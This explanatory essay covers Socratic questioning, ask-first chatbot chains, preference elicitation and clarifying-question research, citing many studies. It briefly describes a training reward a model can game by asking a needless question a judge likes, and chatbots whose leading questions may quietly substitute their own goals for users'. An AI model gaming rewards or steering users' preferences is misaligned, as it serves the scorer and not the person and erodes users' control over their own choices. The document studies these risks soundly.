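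These rules are hard to turn into instructions for a machine. Piaget said he could not state precise rules for classifying an individual reply and that the skill came with practice. He was also studying what children believed about the world, so he could at least compare one child's answer with many others.

### What Socratic therapy and tutoring achieve

The best-known result from therapy is modest. Oldt (2015), in *Socratic questioning improves depressive symptoms regardless of therapeutic relationship*, reports a study by Justin Braun and colleagues of 55 adults with depression in a 16-week course of cognitive therapy. Observers rated how much Socratic questioning therapists used in each of the first three sessions. When the rating for a patient's session rose by one standard deviation, the patient's depression score at the next session was 1.51 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 63. The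 study compared patients with themselves, so differences in severity between patients cannot explain the result, which also held after the researchers allowed for how well patient and therapist were getting on. But the researchers did not assign the amount of questioning at random, and a therapist may find it easier to question a patient who is already improving.

Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning*, also studied 55 patients and found a stronger link among those with a pessimistic bias and those not taking antidepressants. A 2023 review, *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery*, found no research on whether patients are better at the end of therapy.

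Later work from the same university offers an explanation. Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, in *Using Socratic questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction*, report evidence that the questions reduce symptoms by changing how patients think. Therapists want this effect, but it is a drawback when the aim is to find out what someone already wants.

Rosé and colleagues ran a small tutoring experiment that people often cite in favour of Socratic questions. They randomly assigned 20 students to a Socratic or a didactic version of the electricity course, both taught by the same tutor through typed messages. In the didactic version, the tutor explained each point before asking about it and asked about 70% as many open questions. The Socratic students' average test score rose from 10.4 to 27.5, and the didactic students' from 14.3 to 25.5. The difference was a trend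 that did not reach the usual level of significance. The Socratic group also happened to have much higher average scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test (1161 against 961). When the researchers took these scores into account, for the 17 students who had them, the difference was not significant (p > 0.20). For each of the 47 rules the course taught, more Socratic than didactic students improved, but abler students would be expected to do that anyway.

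Whether dialogue helps seems to depend on how hard the material is for the students. In *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?*, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) report that students who had not taken college physics learned much more from tutorial dialogue than from reading when the material was meant for people who had. When the material suited the students' level, dialogue was not reliably better.

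How long the questioner waits also matters. In the 1970s the American science educator Mary Budd Rowe studied recordings of primary-school science lessons and found that teachers typically waited only about a second for an answer before speaking again. When she trained teachers to wait three seconds or more, pupils answered more often and at greater length, and offered more evidence for what they said. The teachers also began to ask fewer and more varied questions, so the longer wait may not account for all of the change in pupils' answers.

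Padesky thinks therapists undervalue silence, especially after a question such as "How would you like to be?", and is happy to let a client think about the question at home for a week. Chatbot users can also take as long as they like to reply, but they usually came for an answer and may type the first thing that comes to mind.

### AI tutors that ask questions

*StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, gained as much from AI tutoring as from human tutoring. It is harder to tell how much Socratic questions contribute, because most trials test them together with other things.

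In the trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted messages for human tutors in British classrooms. Pupils who received this help answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by a tutor alone, though the margins of error overlap. One tutor noticed that LearnLM tended to draft questions about what had made pupils think something was the answer, whereas the tutor had aimed to spot the misconception. But the drafts presumably differed from the tutors' usual messages in other ways too, so any improvement may not come from the questions. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) doesn't isolate the effect of questioning either, because Socratic coaching was one of several designs, which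 also included explanations on demand and exam practice.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. The study randomly assigned 65 secondary-school pupils to one of two chatbots with the same language model and interface. The Socratic one, MAIKE, looks for weaknesses in a pupil's essay, drafts eight questions about them and picks one to start with. It then helps the pupil plan a revision without writing any of it. About 40% of the pupils improved their essay scores. The groups differed more clearly in how they worked, with MAIKE pupils spending more of the dialogue on ideas (56% against 44%). Pupils who carried ideas from the discussion into their revisions tended to gain more. Favero and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because the groups were small.

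Questions take time, but people may mind this less than expected. In an experiment with about 400 participants, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared Socratic tutoring on practice problems with giving the correct answer or an explanation. The Socratic sessions lasted 13.3 minutes on average and the others about 7, yet participants rated the Socratic sessions as less burdensome than the explanations. The benefit was larger for those who knew less at the start. These participants had sat down to learn, however, and a tenant in a cold flat might be less patient. Even pupils can be impatient. A tutor in the LearnLM trial described children who had the right answer and, when LearnLM suggested exploring why it was right, replied, "No, I've got it."

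Asking users which chatbot they prefer is a poor substitute for measuring what they learned. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), university instructors discussed their teaching with a Socratic chatbot and with one that gave long explanations. They wrote about 72 more words to the Socratic chatbot, so Socratic questioning may help users reveal more. But only 39% preferred the chatbot they said taught them more.

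Some evaluations involve no learners or patients. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot*, tested an earlier tutor on a language model playing a student. In their sample conversation, the tutor complains that the student is assuming a lot of things and the student immediately agrees, which Piaget would have suspected was a suggested conviction. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Socratic Inquiry*, built a planner that tells a therapy chatbot when to ask a question and what type to use. They measured how often the chatbot asked questions, how its text scored on automatic metrics and what human raters thought of it. These measures give little evidence of whether it would help anyone with depression.

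Degen plans a trial in which about 80 trainee biology teachers will write research questions with either a Socratic tutor or an ordinary chatbot. Degen predicts that experts will rate the Socratic group's questions lower, because the ordinary chatbot can write good ones itself, but that this group will do better later on a new topic. The tutor is designed to put learning ahead of the immediate result, which makes sense for a student. The tenant, however, probably never wants to write to a landlord about a boiler again, so they would get a worse email and a skill they don't need.

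### When the questioner does not know the answer

The electricity tutor in the study by Rosé and colleagues knew that there is no voltage across a closed switch, so the tutor could tell that the student's first answer was wrong, choose a question that would expose the mistake, and stop when the student had understood. A test could then check the student's understanding.

An interviewer who wants to know the tenant's goal has no such advantage. If the tenant says they only want the heating back, no fact about boilers makes that the wrong thing to want. Questions that moved them towards a rent claim would look like successful tutoring, but they might only have replaced the tenant's goal with the interviewer's. Even a misplaced "Good" could do this, since it shows the tenant which answer the chatbot favours.

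The chatbot may still have information that the tenant lacks, and there is nothing wrong with sharing it. If the law allows a claim for the weeks without heating, a tenant who learns this may start to want the money, and for a good reason. The risk is that a system teaches a goal along with the facts. MAIKE chooses its questions by looking for weaknesses in an argument, which is reasonable when a pupil has an essay to improve, but a tenant might prefer to make a weaker argument and stay on better terms with the landlord.

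This makes Piaget's method seem like the right one to copy, but it falls short when a person's goals conflict, because an interviewer who only records them will leave the conflict in place. Suppose the tenant wants a refund for the three weeks and wants the landlord to renew the lease in the spring. Both may be spontaneous convictions that survive every test, and the tenant may never have considered that pressing for one could endanger the other. Socrates's approach is useful here because the questioner doesn't need to know the answer. The chatbot can put together two things the tenant has said and ask, "Would you still ask for the money if it made him less willing to renew?"

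Conflicting goals differ from conflicting beliefs. Euthyphro has to give up at least one of his claims because they cannot all be true. The tenant can reasonably go on wanting both the refund and the lease, but has to decide which matters more or find a plan that puts less at risk, such as asking for a smaller refund. The question helps the tenant see this choice and leaves the decision to them.

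Padesky describes a case in which such open-ended questions helped. A depressed client called Stuart said he was "a complete failure in every way". One therapist reminded him of his successes to change his mind. Another helped him work out how he would like to be, and he said he wanted to talk to his children more, laugh more and encourage them. The second therapist could not have known that in advance. Padesky also advises therapists to smile and show keen interest when clients talk about such hopes. This encouragement is part of the treatment for a depressed client, but Piaget would have worried that it could influence the client's answers. A chatbot that is enthusiastic about every goal will also not help a user choose between two.

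A system should therefore probably find out what the user wants before challenging it, because afterwards it can no longer tell what the user originally wanted. It should also challenge a goal only when the answer would affect what it writes. Even then, the benefit may be hard to measure. If a tenant thinks it over and decides to leave the rent alone, the email will be much the same as the one they first asked for, and a test that compared only the emails would show little benefit from the questions.

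## Letting a language model interview the user first

A chatbot usually starts writing its answer as soon as it receives a request. In an ask-first chain, the same model does several smaller jobs first, each in a separate call with its own instructions. The tenant's request for an email about a broken boiler could go through the chain like this:

1. List what is missing. The first call contains the request and an instruction to list what a good email would depend on, without writing it. The list might include when the boiler failed, whether the landlord knows, what the tenant wants him to do, what the tenant would rather avoid, and which country's law applies.
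2. Choose the questions. The second call picks the few items that would change the email most and turns them into questions. The first is open: "What would you like to happen once your landlord has read this?" The others are about the dates and about whether there is something the email should avoid.
3. Collect the replies. The tenant writes that the boiler broke three weeks ago and that they rang the landlord that weekend. They want it mended and some of the rent back, but they don't want to fall out with him because the lease ends in the spring.
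4. Merge everything into one brief, a short statement of what the email has to do. It should give the history, ask for a repair date, request a reduction for the weeks without heating, and stay friendly. The brief also lists what is still unknown, such as the exact date of the phone call and whether the law gives the tenant a right to a reduction. The tenant can correct it.
5. Write the answer. A fresh call receives only the brief and produces the email.
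6. Check the answer against the brief. If the draft claims a legal right to 30% off the rent, this last call should flag the claim, because the brief lists the legal position as unknown.

The check compares the email with the brief, not with what the tenant wants. If the tenant had replied only "get it fixed", an email that asked for just a repair would pass. The tenant's best chance to notice the gap is in step 4, where the brief serves the same purpose as a doctor's summary.

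### Tests with invented users and real ones

Fu and Du (2025), in *First Ask Then Answer*, fit most of this chain into one prompt. They instruct the model to take the view of an expert in the relevant field, ask for any missing key information, and answer once the user has replied. If nothing is missing, the model should answer straight away. The questions typically cover the user's background, constraints, preferences, surroundings and history. For "How to manage my diabetes?", they cover blood sugar levels, medication, diet and exercise.

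The model asks all its questions at once, which keeps the conversation short and lets the user see how the questions relate. But the model then can't follow up on a reply the way doctors do. If a tenant mentions both the rent and the lease, for example, the model can't ask which matters more.

Fu and Du tested the prompt on 300 incomplete requests from 12 industries. OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote the questions, invented a detailed profile of each user, and answered the questions as that user. It then wrote three responses to each request: one from the incomplete request alone, one after the questions were answered, and one from a full request like one an expert with the whole profile might write. Three other models scored the responses on nine qualities. The average scores were 6.22 for the incomplete request, 8.66 after the questions, and 8.37 for the expert-style request.

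The bare request was bound to do badly in this test, because one of the nine qualities judged was how well the answer used the user's profile, which the judges could see but the model answering the bare request could not. The comparison with the expert's request is more informative, because it suggests that a few questions can get about as much out of a user as an expert would have volunteered. But these simulated users, like the one in Sikes and Sreedharan's test, already had the answers. Fu and Du acknowledge that real people may misunderstand or ignore the questions, and that their conciseness score covers only the final answer, not the work of reading and answering the questions.

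Tix and Binsted, at the University of Hawaii, tested a similar chain on real people. In *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, they describe a web application they built that asks three questions before it writes a letter, email or other short document. The paper includes a complete log of one run, using a request they made up for a lesson plan on the Apollo 11 moon landing. The first call required GPT-3.5 to list exactly three ambiguities or missing facts, even if the request had fewer. The second call turned the list into questions, and the third wrote the lesson plan from the whole exchange.

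The chain also needs a final check. In the log, the invented teacher answered the first question by saying that the class lasted one hour. The finished plan has "1 hour" at the top, but its activities take 10, 15, 20, 15 and 5 minutes, which adds up to 65. This chain had no step for comparing the plan with the teacher's answers.

Eight people tried the application in a pilot study, some more than once, for 14 runs in total. They rated one document written from their request alone and another written after the questions. On a five-point scale, the documents written after the questions scored slightly higher for closeness to what people had hoped for (4.46 against 4.08), and the two versions tied on overall quality at 4.31. Participants liked the questions that gave them new ideas, but saw no point in ones that asked for their name or organisation, which they could fill in later. The ideas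 tended not to reach the document, because GPT-3.5 stuck closely to people's answers and often copied them word for word. It added more new ideas when it had only the request, and some participants found these useful.

For a larger study in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) changed the prompts to produce more thought-provoking questions and more original documents. In this study, 65 people requested 71 documents and compared two versions of each side by side. They preferred the version written after the questions in 41 cases and the other in 25, with no preference in 5 (p = 0.028). About three quarters agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways, and 59% disagreed that answering them was annoying.

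These results probably overstate the benefit of the questions somewhat. People abandoned 14 of the 89 requests they entered, and Tix excluded these, which may have removed people who found the questions tiresome. The model was also told to write a "high-quality document" with "creative original insights" for the version with questions, while for the other it received the user's request and a simpler general instruction. Some of the preference may therefore be due to the extra instructions.

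Users could also revise the documents, and did in 36 cases. Afterwards they still tended to prefer the version with questions, by 18 to 13, but they split 13 to 12 on which version was more useful. Perhaps people who can say what is wrong with a draft don't need an interview beforehand. The tenant is in a different position, because a polite repair email has no visible fault to correct.

### Why the replies go into one brief

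The chain could skip step 4 and write the email straight from the conversation, as Tix and Binsted's application did with its documents. The main evidence against skipping it comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025). They took instructions that models usually handle well, cut them into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

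One of their examples is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the version spread over several messages, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the numbers one by one. A model given the 20 and the 60 but not the melting rate might answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12. A model that has already answered three hours has to abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

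Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Spreading each instruction over several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. When the same pieces arrived together as a list in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss. Models also became much less consistent, and their best and worst runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. They tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own mistakes.

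An ask-first chain avoids the first of these problems because it gathers the facts before it attempts an answer. Its performance probably also drops less than in this experiment, where the models were not told to wait or that more information was coming. But two models tested on shorter conversations did worse even when the instruction was split across just two messages, and an ask-first chain also takes two messages from the user, the request and the set of replies.

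A further test shows why the brief should go to a fresh call. The researchers ran the conversation as before, then had the user repeat everything in one last message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 without this recap and 76.6 with it, but 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The remaining gap presumably comes from the earlier exchange, including the model's own wrong answers. For the same reason, Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

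*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which one model, the mediator, rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions and a second model carries them out. This recovered much of the performance that several models lost in multi-turn conversation.

Training can also reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer in a long conversation as they would answer a single complete message, which restored 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The method in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards a model for not answering when it doesn't yet know enough, and raised performance from 62.6% to 75.1%.

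It is less clear how much the newest models need the merging step. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the experiment with ten models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and had them answer factual questions using a document search. Spreading a question over several messages lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of whether models notice dangers in everyday conversations with pictures, includes stronger models and found smaller, mixed effects. On one of its two measures, merging the messages into one lowered GPT-6 Sol's score by 2.7 points, hardly changed Claude Opus 5.5's, and raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 5.3. Noticing a danger is a different task from fitting scattered requirements into one document, so these results don't settle whether the newest models need merging for the boiler email.

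Merging also risks changing the tenant's wording. For some of the search systems that Handa and Azad tested, much of the loss came from rewording the question, even when the whole question arrived in one message. A brief that turns "some of the rent back" into "compensation" could likewise lead a search towards the wrong law, so it is safer to keep the tenant's own words where possible. Even if future models no longer need a brief, writing one would still give the tenant something short to correct.

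### What five minutes of questions can find out

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how well a model had understood the user, which the studies of finished documents do not show. In its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model interviews a person and then predicts that person's judgements about cases the interview did not cover.

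They describe the aim with a formula. Let *f* stand for the person's actual judgements, such as which articles they would like to read. Let *s* stand for what the person has told the model, and *f̂*(*s*) for the model's predictions based on it. A good method keeps this total low, on average across users:

α · *C*(*s*) + β · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*))

*C*(*s*) is the user's effort, for example the number of words they type. *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*)) is the mismatch, the average gap between the predictions and the user's judgements. The weights α and β determine how much each counts.

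Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short interview takes 40 words and leaves a mismatch of 0.30, while a longer one takes 200 words and leaves 0.20. If α is 0.001 and β is 1, the total is 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 for the short interview and 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 for the longer one, so the short one is better. If mistakes matter three times as much, so β is 3, the totals are 0.94 and 0.80, and the longer interview is better. Whether a further question is worth asking therefore depends on the weights. The experiment did not set these weights. It gave everyone up to five minutes and compared how well the model could then predict their judgements.

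Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks using one method. In three of the methods, GPT-4 interviewed the participant by asking open questions (what are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them?), asking yes-or-no questions (do you enjoy articles about health?), or inventing cases for the person to judge, such as a made-up article. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled real news articles as interesting or not. One group received random articles, and the other received articles chosen to cover a wide range of topics. All participants then judged a set of test cases.

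| Task | Test cases | Participants | Open questions compared with a written paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending articles | 16 online articles the person might want to read | 183 | Significantly better |
| Moral judgement | 28 situations in which someone steals a loaf of bread | 121 | About the same |
| Email rules | 54 pieces of text that might be valid email addresses | 84 | Significantly better |

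For each test case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the participant would say yes. The score, p(correct), is the probability it gave to the participant's real answer. If GPT-4 gives a 0.8 chance that someone will want to read an article about tennis, the score is 0.8 if they say yes and 0.2 if they say no. If they say yes and the estimate was 0.6 before the interview, the interview improved the score by 0.2. The researchers averaged these improvements over the test cases after each minute and took the area under the resulting curve, so a method scored higher if it produced useful information early. When they used only the predictions at the end of the five minutes, the interviews still generally did better, but not always significantly.

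Open questions also beat both kinds of labelling in the article task. Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a reader who writes that they like science and dislike finance, and mentions tennis only when the model asks about hobbies. People who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. The moral task may have been easier to cover in writing, because a general rule such as "hunger excuses theft" settles many of the 28 situations.

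In the email task, the interviews' advantage over written paragraphs overstates how much they helped, because the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the participant. One participant, for example, wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Of the interview methods, including open questions, only the invented cases produced a significant improvement over no information.

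The email result also weakened when the researchers used a newer model, GPT-4o, to make predictions from the same transcripts, but the result for articles held. One participant had answered no when asked whether an email address should contain a period after the @ sign. GPT-4o predicted that the participant would reject "user@domain.edu", but the participant accepted it. The participant may have meant only that the period was optional, and a short summary before the test could have cleared this up.

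Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and sometimes less so. But they could not ask the chatbot anything, because the researchers had dropped free conversation after early trials in which the model repeated itself or lost track of the task. The researchers also tried Mixtral, an open model, on the article task. It did about as well as GPT-4 overall but tended to keep asking about the same topic. After one person mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked question after question about it. When the person asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

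This work used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes several later projects, including STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to ask for information it lacks. *TO-GATE* (2025) adds a summarising step much like the brief, but its tests used language models instead of people. These projects extend the method but don't repeat the original comparison with new participants. When Li and colleagues tested the methods on simulated users, the ranking was similar to the one from real people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements, so a method that works with simulated users may not work with people.

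### Whether the interview changed people's preferences

An interview could also make the model's predictions come true by changing what people want. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the people GPT-4 had interviewed with those who had written a paragraph. About the same proportion of each group said yes to each test case, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not changed people's preferences.

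This comparison can't support such a broad conclusion, because it uses averages from different groups of people. Suppose that 12 of 30 people would approve of a certain theft before an interview. If the interview turns five of them against it and persuades five others to approve, 12 people still approve, although a third of the group has changed its mind. The groups were also small, with about 30 people writing paragraphs in each task, so a difference of ten percentage points on a single test case could easily be due to chance. And writing a paragraph about when theft is acceptable may change someone's view, in which case neither group shows what people thought beforehand.

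The interview could also have influenced the result because participants could look back at their conversation while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with the conversation, but couldn't verify that they did. Someone who wanted to be consistent might have repeated an answer they first gave only because the chatbot asked.

The conversation with Mixtral suggests how this could happen. One of Mixtral's questions was whether the fan of post-apocalyptic fiction had looked into how the genre might inspire emergency shelters and food storage. The fan answered no, but added that it sounded interesting. That could be an interest they already had, politeness, or a constructed preference that began with the question. To find out how often interviews change people's minds, researchers would need to have one group judge the same cases before and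 after an interview, and a second group judge them twice without one.

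## When models ask, and when a question is worth asking

In the experiments described so far, researchers told the model to interview the user. Chatbot users rarely give that instruction, so it matters whether the model asks questions without being told to.

### How often models ask unprompted

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how models judge ambiguous questions with how they answer them. It used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous and, in a separate test, simply answered it.

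When the task was to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they answered the same questions, none asked for clarification more than 5% of the time, and seven did so less than 1% of the time. Most asked even less often when the researchers supplied relevant passages from Wikipedia.

The gap is real, but the models recognized ambiguity less reliably than the title suggests. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. If it had asked for clarification every time, it would have bothered most users whose questions were clear. The test also counted a reply that listed all three actresses as an answer, although that may be the best way to handle the question.

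Newer models ask somewhat more than these older ones. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out, they collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and compared the first wording of each question with the last. The first version often lacked a limit such as a time or place (45% of cases), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests.

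When every such detail was missing, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the test. Two smaller agents built for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2% or fewer. When only a limit on the question was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in under 2% of runs. In most runs, the agent gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

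One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu's report was mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. On one test, removing all the details cut the agents' scores by 60% to 65%. The share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly, so a user would see a well-sourced report on a slightly different subject. The scoring is harsh because it measures each report against details the agent never received, but a user who had those details in mind would lose just as much. Wen and colleagues did not test closed commercial research tools, which may ask clarifying questions more often.

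The best evidence from everyday use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped work, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It also stopped for other reasons, such as to request passwords, test results or permission. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. The figures also leave out sessions in which Claude should have asked but didn't.

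### Why training favours answering

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of single replies. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the tenant with the broken boiler. One is a finished email to the landlord, and the other asks what the tenant wants the email to achieve. The email looks more helpful. The rater never sees the following week, when the boiler works but the tenant has still paid full rent, so the model learns to write the email. Su and Cardie suggest that models hide their doubts for this reason, although their experiment did not test the explanation.

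One solution is to reward a reply for how the whole conversation turns out. In CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user continues the conversation from each possible reply, and the training system gives each reply the average score of the conversations that follow it. If the simulated tenant wants money off the rent, the question now scores higher than the immediate email because it leads to a better email. In a test with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent on their tasks by 10.4%. Most later work in this line has been tested only on simulated users.

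One of these successors, *Reasoning While Asking* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), teaches a model to interrupt its own reasoning with questions. The researchers found the points in worked solutions where the model was least certain of its next words, and had another model insert a question and a reply there. They then trained the model with rewards. A correct final answer earns a base score, plus a bonus if questions helped the model reach it. The bonus depends on how helpful another model judges the questions to be, and it shrinks as their number grows. With a limit of five questions, the bonus is largest for one question, half that for three and zero for five.

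A model scores zero for a wrong answer, however good its questions were. If it answers correctly without asking anything, it gets only the base score, so even when it already has enough information, it can raise its score by asking one question that the judge likes.

The trained model solved 32.7% of maths problems, compared with 20.8% for a version that worked without a user's replies. On coding tasks, the figures were 22.9% and 10.9%. In document editing, the task most like the boiler email, the two versions scored almost the same on overlap with the intended text (41.4 and 41.1). The training clearly helped there, but the user's replies added almost nothing.

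### What a question is worth

A model that asks about everything would be as tiresome as one that never asks. Simple arithmetic shows when a question is worth asking.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 tenants who ask for an email about a broken boiler want only a repair, and the other 30 also want money off the rent. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the system answers without asking, its best guess is an email that requests only the repair. This is right for 70 of the 100 tenants, so it is worth 0.7 on average.

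The system could instead ask whether the tenant wants money off. Let *r* be the probability that the reply matches what the tenant really wants, and assume it is the same for both groups. Let *c* be the burden of the question in time and patience. If *r* is 0.9, 63 of the 70 repair-only tenants say they want only the repair, and 27 of the other 30 say they want the money. The system follows the replies and gets 90 emails right, so asking is worth 0.9 − *c*. Asking is better than answering immediately if *c* is less than 0.2.

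If *r* is only 0.6, then 18 of the 30 tenants who want money say so, but so do 28 of the 70 who don't. Among the 46 who say they want money, most don't. The system does better to ignore the reply and write the repair email for everyone, which it could have done without asking. In general, for replies that are right at least half the time:

value of asking = max(*r*, 0.7) − *c*

A reply that is right 70% of the time or less is therefore worth nothing here, and the tenant still had to answer a question. The threshold is the system's confidence in its best guess. If tenants were evenly split between the two goals, a reply with *r* = 0.6 would be worth 0.1.

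Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that both mistakes are equally bad. If a right answer matters three times as much to the tenants who want money, the best single guess is to write the rent email for everyone, which is worth 0.9. Following replies with *r* = 0.6 is worth 0.96, so even these poor replies now have some value. Doctors reason the same way when they ask about rare but dangerous symptoms.

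The other assumption is that both groups misreport equally often. Tenants who want money may be too polite to say so, while few tenants would ask for money they don't want. If half of the 30 who want money say so and nobody else does, the system gets 85 emails right. A yes is then completely reliable but a no leaves some doubt, so only the tenants who said no might be worth asking again.

### Choosing which question to ask

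A request usually has more than two possible goals, and a system can ask about only a few of them. A common approach is to ask the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal the most.

Researchers measure the uncertainty with entropy. If the possible goals *G* have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H*(*G*) = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. A question's expected information gain is the entropy before the reply minus the average entropy after it.

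Suppose the tenant might want a repair, a temporary heater, money off the rent or an early end to the lease, and all four are equally likely. The entropy is then 2 bits. "Do you want to end the lease?" separates one goal from the other three and provides 0.81 bits of information if the tenant answers truthfully. "Is this only about getting the flat warm again?" splits the goals two and two and provides 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-no question. An open question about what should happen next could provide all 2 bits, though a reply like "just get it sorted" reveals very little.

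Information and value are different things, however. The table returns to the 70 and 30 tenants and shows both for replies of different quality.

| Chance that the reply is right | Emails right out of 100, if the system asks | Value of the question before its cost | Information gained, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
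| 1.0 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

At a reliability of 0.7, the reply gives the system some information about the tenant but never enough to change the email. A perfectly reliable reply is also useless if it only distinguishes between two goals that call for the same email. A system that chooses questions only for the information they provide will ask some of both kinds.

In practice, nobody can list every goal a user might have or every reply they might give. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid this problem in training, where they know the simulated customer's true goal. They measure how much probability the model gives to a written statement of that goal before a question and after the reply, and reward the question for the increase. A question that misleads the model gets a negative reward, and asking nothing gets zero.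 The simulated customer reveals information only when the question is specific and relevant. If it revealed information more freely, the model would learn that any vague question is rewarded.

The researchers tested the trained model on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Without clarifying questions, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks. When an untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task, the agent completed 14.9%. After training on information gain, the same model asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent completed 17.8%. The researchers also trained a version on another model's ratings of question quality, and success fell to 13.2%, which suggests that questions that look good can be worse than none. The differences are small, though. The airline test had 50 tasks, so the trained model's three-point advantage there amounts to one or two tasks.

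A system with real users has no direct access to their true goals, so Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use disagreement between models as a substitute. They give the same request to several models and group the answers by meaning. If the answers fall into several groups, the request probably needs clarifying. The researchers then write several possible questions, simulate a reply to each, have the models answer again, and keep the question that leads to the most agreement. They use this process to build training data, from which a single model learns to make the decision in one step.

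Disagreement between models would probably not reveal the need for a question about the boiler email, because every model would write much the same polite request for a repair. Yang and colleagues recognise that models can agree on an answer even when essential information is missing, so they use a further model to check the request for gaps. Their way of choosing questions has a similar weakness. If the system asks a leading question about getting the boiler fixed quickly and the tenant says yes, the models will agree even more closely on an email that leaves out the rent. The reward that Deng and colleagues use would avoid this problem, because it checks the reply against the true goal.

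### Coding agents that question the client

Questions should be worth more when a wrong guess wastes hours of work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and some project files, questioned a simulated client with no set limit, and then built the software without further help. A project counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

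Two of the smaller models also worked without a client, and with the full requirements from the start:

| Share of projects completed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No client to ask | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Questions allowed during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The agents could read the project files in every condition, so the first row shows how little they could work out on their own. Both models did much better after asking questions, but still well short of how they did with the full requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models, completed 67% of the projects after asking questions.

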